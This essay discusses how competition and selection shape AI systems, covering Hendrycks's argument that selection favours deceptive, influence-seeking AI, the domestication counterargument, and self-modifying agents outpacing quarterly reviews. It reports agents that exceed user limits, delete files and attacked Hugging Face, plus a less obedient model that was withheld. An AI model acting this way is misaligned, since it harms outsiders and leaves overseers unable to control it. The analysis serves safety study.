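Developers may build dozens of products on a successful base model and use it as the starting point for its successors. This helps safety when the base model is sound, because each product inherits a system that people have already tested extensively. But the products also inherit any fault those tests missed.

Competition between products can't remove a fault that they all have. If every wolf in a population has the same weak heart, the wolves with the most pups will also have weak hearts. Similarly, customers who switch products may be switching between copies of the same base model. Clean records from ten products built on the same model aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because if an unusual kind of document makes the base model fail, all ten may fail at the same time.

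Keeping several unrelated lines of models would provide variation for selection to act on. It would also cost more and divert resources from the model that scores best today to models that score worse.

### Competition between developers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will tend to favour AI systems with undesirable traits. Many developers produce different AI systems, later systems retain much from earlier ones, and some spread more widely than others. These are the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection. Competing companies and armed forces have a reason to give AI more work and less supervision, because waiting for human approval slows them down. Hendrycks expected the systems that spread under these pressures to be good at gaining influence and, when useful, at deceiving people. He called such systems selfish in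 the biological sense, which refers to how a trait promotes its own spread, not to feelings or motives.

Others have described similar pressures without relying on evolutionary theory. Bengio and colleagues write that developers who take less care, perhaps because they perceive competition, run a greater risk of losing control of an AI system. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi worries that people will keep giving AI systems more autonomy because it works better for them locally, even if developers can make each system do what its user wants.

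The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that the evolution of AI looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they can choose gentle ones. In a Siberian experiment that began in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes for tolerance of people, and within a few generations some cubs wagged their tails and sought human company. Developers can likewise keep the models that follow instructions and discard the ones that don't. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

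The comparison with breeding fits the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra well, since OpenAI found that the system was more capable but less obedient and didn't release it. But Belyaev's fox experiment worked because he could observe how the foxes behaved towards people and selected directly for that behaviour. Selecting for something else can have unwelcome results. Bulldogs bred for flat faces, for example, struggle to breathe. Like the argument at the start, breeding for docility therefore requires that the breeder's measure track docility and that situations in which an animal or a model might misbehave come up before it is too late.

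Developers also face selection themselves, and nobody is breeding them. The Price equation can show how this might interact with what they do to their products. Suppose two AI agents have equal shares of the market. One stays within its user's limits in 90% of difficult tasks and the other does so in 98%, for an average of 94%. The looser agent finishes more jobs, so it has a relative fitness of 1.2, and the stricter one has 0.8. (All of these numbers are invented.) The covariance term is then

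(1.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.98)/2 − 0.94 = −0.008

Customers' choices alone would lower the average from 94% to 93.2%. But if both developers also retrain their agents before the next release, raising each agent's figure by two percentage points, the second term of the equation is +0.02. The average then rises to 95.2%, even though the looser agent has gained customers.

Hendrycks's argument is mostly about the first term, while Boudry and Friederich emphasise people's ability to direct the process. In this example, both are right about the direction of the effect they describe, and the result depends on which effect is larger. Competition can also affect the second term, because a developer that is losing customers may spend less on restraint, and this is a better reason for pessimism than the covariance alone.

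Customers' choices can also favour the stricter agent, because careful products will spread if users leave a company whose agents delete their files. But customers have less reason to leave when the damage falls on someone else. An agent that overwhelms another company's website may still finish its user's task on time. Such harm affects the developer only if it leads to bad publicity, lawsuits or regulation. According to Help Net Security, the two-week pause in training that OpenAI reported in August 2026 followed its agents' attack on another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. This suggests that harm to outsiders can help change a developer's behaviour once it becomes public. Small or hidden harms would put much less pressure on developers.

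### When AI systems do the selecting

Domestication also requires people to keep doing the selecting. Lo and Zhao cite 2026 work by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study evolvable AI, as part of a debate about whether people will continue to direct AI's evolution or it will become increasingly autonomous. Farmer and Belin had already suggested in 1991 that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. They suggested that evolution would then be much faster than in biology, because the organisms could pass on what they had learned and design their own improvements.

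Lo and Zhao describe AIDE², an AI research agent that already modifies its own code repeatedly and evaluates the results. In their model, this kind of search adapts faster than natural selection or inherited learning alone if learning is effective enough. The number of variants worth trying depends on how hard the problem is. On the easiest problems, the gain in speed grows roughly with 2 log n, where n is the number of variants, but on harder ones it soon levels off.

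The speed is useful only if the evaluation is right. Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 shows that with a wrong target, more search brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner. They therefore argue that independent evaluation has to keep pace with autonomous development. A company that reviews a new model every three months has four chances a year to reject a bad one. If a system revised itself every day and the reviews stayed quarterly, about 90 generations would pass between reviews, with all the selection in that time done by the system's own evaluator.
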